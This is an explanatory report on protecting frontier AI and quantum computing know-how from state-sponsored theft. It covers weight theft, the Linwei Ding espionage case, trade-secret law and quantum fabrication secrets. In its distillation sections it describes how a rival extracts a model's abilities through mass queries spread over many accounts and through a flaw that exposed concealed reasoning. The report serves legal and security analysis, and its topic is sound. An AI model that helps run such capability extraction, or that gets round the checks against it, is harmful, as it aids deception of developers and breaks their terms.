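# Protecting AI and quantum computing know-how from state-sponsored theft

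## What the companies hold and who tries to take it

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A younger industry builds quantum computers, machines that calculate with the quantum states of atoms, photons or superconducting circuits. Companies in both fields hold know-how that foreign governments want. Know-how is everything a company must know to build its technology, both what it has written down and the unwritten skills of its staff. A government that obtains it by spying, or through a firm or person acting for it, saves much of the time and money spent on the original research.

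During the Cold War, government laboratories, military sites and a fairly small group of defence contractors held much of the most sensitive American technology. David Feith argued in his 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, that a very large share of it is now held by private companies, whose employees travel, change jobs, publish research and work with outside contractors. Those companies therefore have to do some of their own counterintelligence (detecting, misleading or stopping foreign intelligence services), which used to be mostly the state's job.

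### What an AI company holds

A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) divided an AI company's trade secrets into its models and their three inputs: algorithms, data and hardware. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Business plans are trade secrets too. These secrets differ enormously in size, which strongly affects how each can be stolen.

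Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. Toner put the file for a leading model at several terabytes. Copying four terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about nine hours, so a thief could finish overnight, though an alert security team would have time to notice. The thief gets the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it, and can remove its safeguards. Running the model at scale still takes a lot of chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, since a company may not detect a copy and has little reason to announce one.

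It is less clear how long stolen weights stay valuable. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, a successful theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage. Yusuf Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models trail the American frontier by seven months on average. If that is right, stealing a model already on the market would put a Chinese developer about seven months further ahead than it would otherwise be. An unreleased model would be worth more, and a thief could use any strong model to speed up work on the next one. The seven-month figure still seems the better starting point, because it comes from comparing actual models, while the estimate of "years" is a judgement.

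Algorithmic insights are methods and experimental findings that make training or running AI cheaper or better. Toner noted that one of them may fit in a few sentences, or even one. It can leave a company in an internal document, a chat message or the head of a researcher who changes jobs, and network monitoring won't catch the last of these. Companies publish fewer of these insights than they used to, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of research questions, says that protecting them is probably more neglected than protecting weights. An insight keeps its value until a rival publishes or rediscovers it, and the owner can't control when that happens. Until then, a thief can use it to improve every later model they train, whereas stolen weights give them a single version of one model.

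Training data is the largest item. A frontier model is trained on trillions of words, and a trillion English words take up about six terabytes as plain text. Much of this data comes from the open internet, where a rival can gather it too. The scarcer part is examples that people wrote or graded for training, which companies often buy from outside suppliers. Good examples can keep improving new models for years, though a developer will want harder ones as its models get better. The training code is tiny compared with the data and becomes outdated as engineers rewrite it.

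Toner judged stolen chip designs to be of limited use to anyone without access to a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC operates the overwhelming majority of those factories. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's own AI chips. Feith gave the total as more than 2,000 pages. Designs become outdated as each new generation of chips replaces the last, but a competent engineer can probably still learn something from them.

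Business plans are the smallest files these companies hold and usually lose their value fastest. The documented thefts of such plans come from older industries. Darren Tromblay's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes Chinese military hackers targeting the solar manufacturer SolarWorld's correspondence with its lawyers and the aluminium producer Alcoa's internal discussions about a Chinese partner. Other intruders took oil companies' bid information, which is worthless to a spy once the auction closes. An AI company's equivalents would be chip orders, data-centre sites, prices and release dates.

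### Written and tacit knowledge

All of this except the contents of researchers' heads is written knowledge, which a thief can copy exactly. Tacit knowledge is what people can do but have not put into words, and often could not. Tromblay retells an example from the journalist John Fialka. After China opened to the United States in 1979, it bought airliners from the American manufacturer McDonnell and demanded as part of the deal the right to make larger and larger pieces of them in Chinese factories. A drawing of a nose cone shows what shape to make, but the factories learned how to make nose cones and fuselages well by making them. New Chinese fighter aircraft began to appear with better-built fuselages and aluminium skins.

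The evidence in this story is mostly timing, so there may be other reasons for the better fighters. The story still shows why tacit knowledge is hard to protect. Nobody hacked anything, and McDonnell agreed to the terms. People gain tacit knowledge through practice and take it with them, so joint production and hiring can transfer it when a stolen file could not. Most such transfers are lawful, and Tromblay calls the movement of talent a legitimate and even beneficial part of innovation.

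### The collectors

American officials most often accuse China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian foreign intelligence service that Beijing formed in 1983, of trying to steal this know-how. Besides its central office, the ministry has provincial departments and municipal bureaus that run their own operations. Tromblay reports that the Jiangsu office targeted American aerospace technology. In 2021 US prosecutors charged people tied to the Hainan office with a hacking campaign that ran from 2011 to 2018 and used university staff to find hackers and linguists.

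Military intelligence is the other main Chinese collector. In 2014 the United States indicted five officers of Unit 61398, which belonged to the army's Third Department and specialised in cyber espionage. The unit names in such cases predate a reorganisation of the Chinese military that began at the end of 2015. In his written testimony to Congress, *25 Years After 9/11*, Seth Jones also included the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry, among the services that gather intelligence on the United States.

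Private firms also take part, some of them under contract. Italy arrested Xu Zewei in July 2025 at the request of the United States. According to Tromblay, Xu had worked for a Shanghai technology company while taking hacking instructions from the city's state security bureau. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges organisations to help with intelligence work. A Chinese supplier or investor could therefore be made to help, though the law is not evidence that any particular one has done so.

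In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware gangs would all keep trying to break into government and private networks. She called China and Russia the most persistent (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). She said the attackers wanted to collect intelligence, prepare for later disruption and make money, and that North Korea probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 alone. The official accusations against Russia, Iran and North Korea are therefore about hacking in general, while nearly all the public allegations about AI know-how in particular concern China.

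Beijing rejects those allegations. In April 2026, after the White House accused Chinese groups of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the claims "utterly groundless", as reported in CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington said Beijing "attaches great importance" to intellectual property, according to Aaj News' *White House accuses China of industrial-scale theft of AI technology*. In July, the commerce ministry objected to the politicisation of technology trade, in a statement Toner's centre translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

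In September a US advisory on distillation named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's commerce ministry replied that companies everywhere, including American ones, use the same technique and that Washington wanted a monopoly, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's AI to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

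These replies mix denial of the facts with defence of the practice. They mostly concern querying public models and don't address the individual prosecutions. But Beijing has a point about self-reliance, and some of its critics accept it. Toner told the Senate that Chinese AI scientists are innovative and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that they only steal.

### The routes out

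David Shedd, a former acting director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told another congressional committee in June 2026 that China blends hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and commercial investment in one campaign, as reported by Mark Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*. A company has to watch at least six routes:

- **A recruited insider.** An insider is anyone with authorised access, contractors and executives included. Tromblay distinguishes employees who take files to a new job, employees who stay and keep passing information, and employees who let someone else in.
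- **Hacking.** In 2009 a Google employee clicked a link in a message, and intruders later traced to China took part of the company's source code. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and extracted details of how the company develops its technology. Toner, who recounts the case, does not tie that attacker to any state.
- **A compromised supplier.** In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American AI companies. Toner thought much of it usable for training advanced models. Again, she names no state behind it.
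- **An investment or partnership.** The McDonnell bargain was one. A would-be investor can also ask for technical details before signing, and then walk away with them.
- **An approach to an executive.** A Chinese state recruitment plan for foreign experts, which Tromblay describes as the successor to the better-known Thousand Talents Program, seeks technical staff and managers in senior posts at internationally known companies.
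- **Querying a public model.** Distillation is training one AI model on the outputs of another, here without the owner's permission. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through over 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese firms. This route yields training material and cannot yield the weights themselves.

ODNI's *Secure Innovation*, the American government's guidance for technology companies, also lists physical entry, foreign travel and exposure to foreign law as risks. It covers Russian as well as Chinese law, noting that Russia's Federal Security Service can compel a company to hand over data stored in Russia and forbid it from telling the data's owner.

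### What Congress heard in July 2026

On 21 July 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held an open hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. The hearing was part of a yearlong review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, according to the committee's notice, *Crawford Announces Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026). AI laboratories became one of its main subjects. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told members that anyone working at China's Ministry of State Security today is "looking at frontier model companies". He wanted the government to rethink counterintelligence because some of the people who "hold the keys" now work outside government.

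The other witnesses broadly agreed, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" because the fight against terrorism drew resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, Joe Biden's adviser on AI, said that targets had widened to include private companies and that he expected AI to change how agencies detect human spies. Jones warned that many states are poorly equipped to follow Chinese espionage. Defense One also noted that recent executive orders require the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from foreign spies, but AI has no comparable dedicated counterintelligence framework.

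This was expert opinion about incentives, and Defense One's account of the hearing includes no new case of theft from an AI laboratory. The inference is still reasonable, because the laboratories hold something valuable and portable, and the Chinese services have pursued such things in other industries for decades.

Feith told the committee that a start-up can go from obscure to strategically important within months, when a prototype works. He called this change crossing a "counterintelligence threshold", and said the US government has no systematic way of noticing when it happens. He also said Beijing is already looking for such companies through their investors, research partners, suppliers and customers.

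### The Secure Innovation advice

Governments do have advice for companies at that stage. On 17 October 2023 the heads of the domestic security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, the intelligence alliance known as the Five Eyes, appeared together in public for the first time, at Stanford University. They launched five principles, which NPSA's *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation* sets out. (The NPSA, or National Protective Security Authority, is the part of Britain's security service MI5 that advises organisations on protection.)

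1. **Know the threats.** Understand how state-backed and other hostile actors might try to get the technology.
2. **Secure your environment.** Set up a system for managing security risk, in which someone owns each risk, identifies it, assesses it and reduces it.
3. **Secure your products.** Build security in from the start, and keep track of intellectual assets.
4. **Secure your partnerships.** Manage the risks that come with investors, suppliers and collaborators.
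5. **Secure your growth.** Manage the risks of entering new markets and hiring more people.

MI5's *Five Eyes launch drive to secure innovation* (2023) describes a free quick-start guide for founders and leaders of technology start-ups, university spin-outs and other small and medium-sized firms, many of them without a security specialist. In 2024 the Five Eyes countries extended the campaign with shared guidance, including separate advice for investors. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (US NCSC) issued the American version. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (UK NCSC) had helped to write the original British guidance.

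Most of the advice is sensible and cheap to follow, such as identifying the most important assets, restricting access to the people who need it, and asking who is behind an investor's money. The American version also acknowledges that non-disclosure agreements are unlikely to stop an intentionally hostile actor. The advice suits a thirty-person quantum start-up better than a frontier AI laboratory, which probably took the basic steps long ago and has to worry about the most capable intelligence services. A company that follows all five principles may still not know which attackers it can keep out.

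## What counts as state-sponsored theft

People use "theft" to describe four ways of getting an AI company's know-how, only two of which are clearly crimes. In ordinary trade-secret theft, someone takes a secret so that they or another business can profit from it. Economic espionage, in US law, is stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the answers of the company's model, without accessing the company's files. The fourth way, which is lawful, is to read what the company's researchers publish and to hire them.

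In everyday use, state-sponsored theft is theft that a government orders, pays for or directs. No American offence is defined quite that way. The offence of economic espionage is broader, because a thief can commit it without dealing with a foreign government, but it covers only trade secrets.

| | What the taker gets | Link to a foreign government | Position in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | A trade secret | The thief intends or knows that one will benefit | Crime, up to 15 years per count |
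| Trade-secret theft | A trade secret | None needed | Crime, up to 10 years per count |
| Distillation | A model's answers | None needed | Breaks the owner's terms of service; lawyers can argue about the rest |
| Hiring and publication | Skills and published findings | None needed | Lawful, if no trade secret comes along |

### The Economic Espionage Act

Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act in 1996. Its two main offences, sections 1831 and 1832 of the federal criminal code, share most of their wording. Both appear in the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer. Under either section, prosecutors must prove that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received it without authorisation. They must also prove what the defendant had in mind:

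- For economic espionage (section 1831), the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, a foreign instrumentality or a foreign agent.
- For theft of trade secrets (section 1832), the defendant intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, which an AI company's secrets nearly always do.

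A foreign instrumentality is any entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates, as the law firm Sidley explains in *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. A state-owned manufacturer therefore counts. Neither section mentions the thief's nationality.

In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to dismiss the espionage charges against Ding. Ding had argued that "espionage" implied a government sponsor, and that he had never passed the secrets to anyone. Chhabria rejected both arguments, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). The law doesn't require a sponsor or a disclosure, and the benefit to the foreign government can be reputational, strategic or tactical as well as financial.

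Prosecutors who charge an attempt or a conspiracy don't have to prove that the information really was a trade secret, as the law firm Orrick noted in *In a Blockbuster Economic Espionage Act Prosecution, an Attempt by the Government* (2019). This suits undercover operations, in which investigators can offer a suspect harmless documents.

### Reasonable measures

To prove a completed theft, prosecutors must show that the company took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. If a company leaves its training methods on an open server, someone who copies them commits neither offence.

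Security measures can be "reasonable" even if they fail to stop a thief, since otherwise no stolen information could qualify as a trade secret. The Department of Justice listed the measures Google took. Guards patrolled its campuses, cameras covered most building entrances, and employees needed a badge to enter and additional permission for some floors. Guests had to register in advance and be escorted. On the network, Google required two-factor authentication, identified each device, logged file transfers and ran a data loss prevention system that monitored certain data leaving the network. It limited access to the files at issue to employees whose work related to them.

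Every Google employee also signed an agreement to hold confidential information "in strict confidence", keep no copies after leaving and take no outside work that conflicted with Google's business. New employees signed a code of conduct and took security training, which they repeated periodically.

What counts as reasonable protection depends on the size of the company and the value of the secret, so a start-up can probably satisfy a court with much less than a large company. The law firm Steptoe advises companies to review how they define, label and safeguard their trade secrets. This is fairly easy for chip designs and model weights, but much harder for algorithmic insights, which may never be put in a document that can be labelled. To sue over a stolen insight, a company will probably need to show that it wrote the insight down, or at least told staff to treat that line of work as secret.

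### What Ding copied, and how Google missed it

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped its data centres run AI workloads efficiently. The job gave him legitimate access to designs for the whole system. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he copied the contents of internal files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account.

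The seven categories of trade secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips and of the machines built around them, the machines that hold chips bought from another company, the software for both, and a custom network card with its software. In total, Ding moved 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The figure Feith gave Congress, more than 2,000 pages, matches the government's count of pages containing trade secrets.

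Copying through Apple Notes helped Ding evade immediate detection, probably because the new PDFs no longer resembled the original files. Controls that relied on his honesty also failed, because he did not tell Google about his involvement with two other companies. In June 2022 the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. He spent the following winter in China and helped Rongshu raise money. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips.

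Ding's location should have been easier to check. In December 2023 a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building on three days when Ding was in China. Google had an automatic alert for employees who logged in from one place while their badge was scanned in another, but prosecutors did not mention it going off. Google also restricted network access for employees travelling to China, but Ding uploaded more files from there on 2 December, to a second personal account.

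Google did notice that upload. Ding told an investigator on 8 December that he had wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed an affidavit stating that he had destroyed all his copies. Google did not discover the earlier uploads until 29 December, after learning that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he had also downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which puts the download after the affidavit.

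Google then quickly cut off Ding's access, found the old uploads in its logs and saw the badge trick on camera footage. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight. The logs and cameras provided very useful evidence, but 19 months too late to serve as a warning. The most avoidable mistake was probably taking Ding's word on 8 December, when Google's own logs already showed a year of uploads.

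### The verdicts and the acquittal

Ding's trial opened in San Francisco in January 2026. His lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law. "You can be a bad employee", Lora Krsulich told the jury (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). In closing, the defence added that there was no evidence that Ding intended to use the documents for his start-up or for the Chinese government (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026).

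Prosecutors had several pieces of evidence that pointed to the Chinese state. Ding had cited China's national AI policy in a presentation to investors. He had also applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai, promising to help China match international computing infrastructure. Zhisuan planned to sell to government agencies and universities. Prosecutors also argued that Ding meant to help two state-controlled entities develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

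After three hours, the jury found the former Google worker guilty on all fourteen counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secret (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026)). An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. On 29 June, Judge Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions or order a new trial, but he put off deciding whether the government had proved intent to benefit China, as MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August, he acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. A judge can do this after a guilty verdict only if no rational jury could have convicted on the evidence.

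Much of the dispute was about dates. The indictment placed the offences between June 2022 and April 2023, but most of the evidence about the Chinese state came from September to December 2023. The thief must have the intent or knowledge at the time of the theft. At a hearing in June, Chhabria told prosecutors that it was "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in the autumn. According to Courthouse News, they replied that Ding had planned to work with the state from the start, in May 2022, and that his download in December 2023 continued the same crime. Chhabria doubted that the evidence supported the first argument. On the second, he thought that the theft was complete by April and that the government had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

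The ruling also depended on who was supposed to benefit. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues had government ties or that Ding meant to give secrets to an official. By late 2023, the judge said, Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). Chhabria had called the state connection "dubious" a year before the ruling, when he let the charges go to trial.

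The point about dates seems right, but the point about benefit is more debatable. Selling a government a supercomputer built on stolen designs benefits that government, and Chhabria had accepted in 2025 that a plan to provide services to government bodies could support the charge. If prosecutors had charged the December download separately and argued it clearly, they might have kept at least some of the espionage counts. The acquittal is therefore weaker evidence about the law than it looks, because it depended heavily on how the government built this case.

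On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing his conviction. The government can appeal the acquittal, but it would have to meet a demanding standard and had not said whether it would appeal when the ruling came out, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

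### How often these prosecutions succeed

Prosecutors have long struggled to prove the elements of section 1831 that turn trade-secret theft into a national security crime, according to an MLex analysis of nearly three decades of cases (Ritti, 2026, *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions*).

The prosecution of Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, recently failed. The US government accused it of paying Walter Liew, an engineer in California, for the method that DuPont, an American chemical company, used to make a white pigment. According to the charges, Chinese officials had made the technology a priority in the early 1990s, and Liew signed contracts with the group worth about $28 million. A jury convicted Liew of economic espionage in 2014, and he was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Sidley describes years of argument over whether prosecutors had properly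 served the summons on Pangang and whether the company had sovereign immunity. The government won the immunity argument twice on appeal, but it permanently dropped the charges one week into the trial, in July 2026, without giving a reason.

Espionage charges have fared better where prosecutors could show a direct link to the state. Liew had the contracts, and Xu Yanjun, whom an Ohio jury convicted in 2021 of plotting to steal aircraft-engine secrets, was an officer of the Ministry of State Security. Ding had neither a contract with the state nor a handler. These are only three defendants, but the pattern is what one would expect from a law that depends on what the thief intended.

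A single success rate for section 1831 would be misleading because prosecutors choose which cases to bring and can drop espionage counts in exchange for a guilty plea to theft. Many companies also never report thefts. In Ding's case, the government proved theft but not espionage, which people could reasonably count as a success or a failure.

Congress is now considering changes to the language that has frustrated prosecutors, according to Ritti. One obvious change would be to cover theft that benefits any foreign company in a strategic industry, whoever owns it. Another would be to ask whether the defendant should have known that a government would benefit. Supporters can argue that Chinese law obliges companies to help with intelligence work, so the state can obtain a secret held by a private company in China, whatever the thief intended. But either change would turn much ordinary theft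 into espionage, and would fall hardest on people with family or business ties to China. It's also unclear how much more either would deter theft, since Ding already faced up to ten years on each theft count and received less than one year in total.

The government also has tools that don't require it to convince a jury. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Earlier that year the Treasury used a 2022 intellectual property law for the first time, according to Steptoe. Sanctions can cut a company off from American business, but they don't recover the stolen designs.

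### Where lawful learning ends

Ding could have taken a lot of knowledge to China legally. An engineer may use general skills at a new employer, including a sense of which designs work. California, where many leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Anyone may read a published paper and build what it describes. Federal trade-secret law also permits independent discovery and reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works.

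A document that Ding circulated at Zhisuan in November 2023 falls on both sides of this line. It contained the claim that "we have experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform" and a proposal to replicate and upgrade that platform. Ding was mostly free to use his experience, but not to replicate the platform from more than a thousand of Google's files.

The line between theft and legitimate use is nearly impossible to police when the knowledge is tacit. If an engineer remembers that a certain training method failed and steers a new employer away from it, the former employer will struggle to prove that anything happened. States take advantage of this through talent plans, which can pay well for people with know-how. Many of these recruits will never need to copy a file.

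### How distillation works

To distil a rival's stronger model, a developer collects prompts that exercise the abilities it wants, such as programming or mathematics. It sends them to that model (the teacher) and saves the answers, and it can discard bad ones, such as code that fails a test. It then trains its own model (the student) on the rest. For each word of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to make that word more probable. After enough examples, the student answers similarly to the teacher, including on questions the developer never sent to the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

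The student learns more if it can also see the teacher's reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported on a flaw at OpenAI that let reasoning traces move between models and could have made distillation cheaper.

Anthropic's figures of 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts average about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer might send that many in a few weeks, so a single account need not look suspicious. If each answer averaged 500 words, which is a guess, the total would be about 8 billion words. That is a tiny fraction of the trillions of words in a frontier model's training data, but it is a lot of material for teaching an existing model particular skills. The figures are Anthropic's own, and they do not measure how much its competitors' models improved.

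The US government has largely taken the companies' side. The White House publicly accused Chinese groups in April 2026 and has committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which The Next Web called unusual. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued the September advisory. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) puts "attack" in quotation marks when describing distillation. That caution seems right, because a distiller sends the same kind of request as any paying customer.

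### Is distillation theft?

The case for calling it theft has four steps:

1. A frontier model's abilities are valuable because rivals lack them, and the owner keeps the weights and training methods behind them secret.
2. With enough of the model's answers, a rival can reproduce a good part of those abilities without doing the original research.
3. The rival gets the answers by deceit, using false accounts and breaking terms that forbid training a competing model.
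4. Getting the value of a secret by deceit amounts to stealing the secret.

Critics can accept the first three steps and still reject the last. They can argue that trade-secret law protects only secret information, and that a distiller obtains none because the weights stay on the owner's servers and the training methods stay unknown. The distiller gets only a collection of answers, each of which the company would have sold to any customer. On this view, studying those answers is a kind of reverse engineering, and a company whose customer breaks the terms of service can close the account or sue for breach of contract. American developers also trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing without asking, which makes their complaint harder to sympathise with.

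AI companies can reasonably argue that the quantity of answers taken matters, citing *Compulife v. Newman*. In that 2020 case, a competitor had collected millions of insurance quotes from a free public website. Anyone could look up one quote, but a federal appeals court held that taking enough of them could amount to taking the secret database that produced them. The comparison is imperfect because enough quotes recreate the database, whereas training on 16 million answers produces a different model that imitates the first.

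The critics therefore seem to have the stronger argument about ordinary answers. But using a flaw to extract reasoning that a company deliberately conceals looks much more like theft of a trade secret, because the company has taken measures to protect the information and the other party has bypassed them. A distiller who uses false accounts may also break fraud laws, whether or not a court finds that they took a secret.

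The September advisory alleged that the Chinese government was probably aware of distillation, but whether the practice is economic espionage under section 1831 also depends on what the thief, rather than the government, intended or knew. If Chhabria's reasoning holds up, a private company that distils a model to sell a better chatbot intends to benefit itself. Prosecutors would need evidence that it also meant to benefit the state, or knew that it would, and they would still have to show that the answers were secret.

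### What this means for guarding weights and staff

A company with perfectly protected weights and loyal staff could still lose something to distillation. It can defend its public service by checking who its customers are, looking for accounts that act together, and limiting how much reasoning the model reveals. None of these defences can be complete, because the company earns its money by giving people useful answers.

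Guarding weights is still worthwhile. By the American account, Chinese developers have been distilling on a large scale, yet their models trail the frontier by about seven months on average, so they evidently don't get everything from the answers. Queries also can't reach unreleased models, most of the algorithmic insights behind a model, or data-centre designs like those Ding took. Distillation somewhat lowers the value of stealing a model that is already on sale, so a company with a limited security budget should probably protect its unreleased models and research findings first.

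A security team that sees a large upload to a personal account has to act on the copying long before anyone knows the motive. In the Ding case, Google lost the same files whether Ding wanted to help the Chinese government or make himself rich, and a federal court needed more than two years to decide which motive prosecutors could prove.

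## Quantum computing know-how and how it differs

A quantum computing company's product is a physical machine that people have to build, cool and keep retuning, so the company has no equivalent of model weights. More of its know-how is therefore in its laboratory and its staff.

Ordinary computers store information in bits, each either 0 or 1. Quantum computers use qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, and they calculate by making those combinations interfere so that wrong answers mostly cancel out. Heat, stray signals and tiny flaws in the material disturb qubits, so much of the engineering is about reducing errors. A large enough quantum computer could break widely used forms of encryption. Some experts expect one in the 2030s, while others call the timing uncertain, according to The Quantum Insider's *Trump Administration Expected to Issue Executive Order on Protecting Quantum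 Research* (2026).

### What a quantum company knows

Companies make qubits from superconducting circuits, trapped ions, neutral atoms, photons or single electrons in silicon. Whichever they choose, they need five kinds of know-how:

- **Qubit design.** The shape and materials of each qubit, and how it connects to its neighbours without disturbing them.
- **Fabrication recipes and yields.** Every temperature, pressure and time used to make the device, and a record of how many devices worked at each setting.
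- **Control electronics.** The equipment that sends precisely timed microwave or laser pulses to the qubits and reads the very faint signals that come back.
- **Calibration.** The procedures for finding the right pulse for each qubit, and for correcting it as the machine drifts.
- **Error-correction decoders.** Programs that work out which errors have probably occurred while a calculation is still running.

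A company also knows which designs it tried and gave up on. That may save a rival more time than any single recipe.

### What a thief could do with a superconducting chip's files

An intruder who copies everything on the servers of a company that makes superconducting chips would get the chip layout file, which gives the position and shape of every component. The file is valuable because the thief's engineers can open it in standard chip-design software and see the result of what may be years of simulation and failed prototypes.

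Making the chip is harder. The key part of a common type of superconducting qubit is a junction of two metal strips, usually aluminium, separated by a layer of aluminium oxide one or two nanometres thick. Engineers grow the oxide by letting oxygen into a vacuum chamber at a set pressure for a set time. The junction's electrical resistance rises very steeply with the thickness of the oxide, and the qubit's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that resistance. If the resistance is 2% too high, the frequency is about 1% too low, or 50 megahertz for a qubit meant to run at 5 gigahertz. In some designs that is enough to make neighbouring qubits interfere with each other.

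The stolen recipe gives the pressure and time that worked in the owner's chamber. A chamber with different pumps and contamination will need different settings, which experienced people will find much faster. Small improvements in qubit reliability matter because a chip's chance of failure grows with the number of qubits it needs. If a chip needs all 100 of its qubits and each has a 99% chance of working, only about 37% of chips will be good. If each has a 99.9% chance, about 90% will be.

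The thief then has to cool the chip. Superconducting processors typically run at 20 millikelvin or below, a fiftieth of a degree above absolute zero, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs most export controls. Most of the control electronics sit outside the refrigerator, and the number of cables needed to reach every qubit is a serious obstacle to building larger machines. Once the chip is cold, someone has to calibrate it, and the owner's saved settings are nearly useless for this because they fit only the owner's chip.

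The calibration software is easier to reuse, because with some adaptation it can find the settings for any similar chip. Decoders are even easier to reuse, because they run on conventional processors and a thief could test one on simulated data the same day. Error correction spreads one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly checks them for signs of error, about once every microsecond in a superconducting machine. The decoder has to interpret those checks as fast as they arrive, or a backlog builds up. Researchers have published several good decoders as free software, though, and the secret part of a company's version is often probably its speed, or how well it matches the errors of one machine.

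How useful a stolen file is therefore depends on the thief. A fabrication recipe would be much more useful to a state with its own chip plant and experienced physicists than to a start-up with no laboratory. In November 2026 the Commission on US Quantum Primacy described research, software and private investment as American strengths, but warned that China's manufacturing and supply chains could erode the US lead, as Johnson (2026) reported in *The US wants its quantum lead to turn into factories and supply chains*. If the commission is right, China is well placed to use a stolen fabrication recipe that most thieves could not.

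### A small field with few suppliers

Michael McLaughlin, a former counterintelligence chief in US Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force, said quantum research combines high strategic value, an open research culture and a concentrated pool of talent. The Quantum Insider reported that foreign intelligence services often look for these traits. A limited number of universities, start-ups, large technology companies and national laboratories do this research.

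Many quantum computing start-ups grew out of university groups. Founders may keep their academic posts, and students move between the laboratory and the company, so it can be unclear where the university's open research ends and the company's secrets begin. In a firm with thirty scientists, one departing scientist can take a large part of the firm's know-how.

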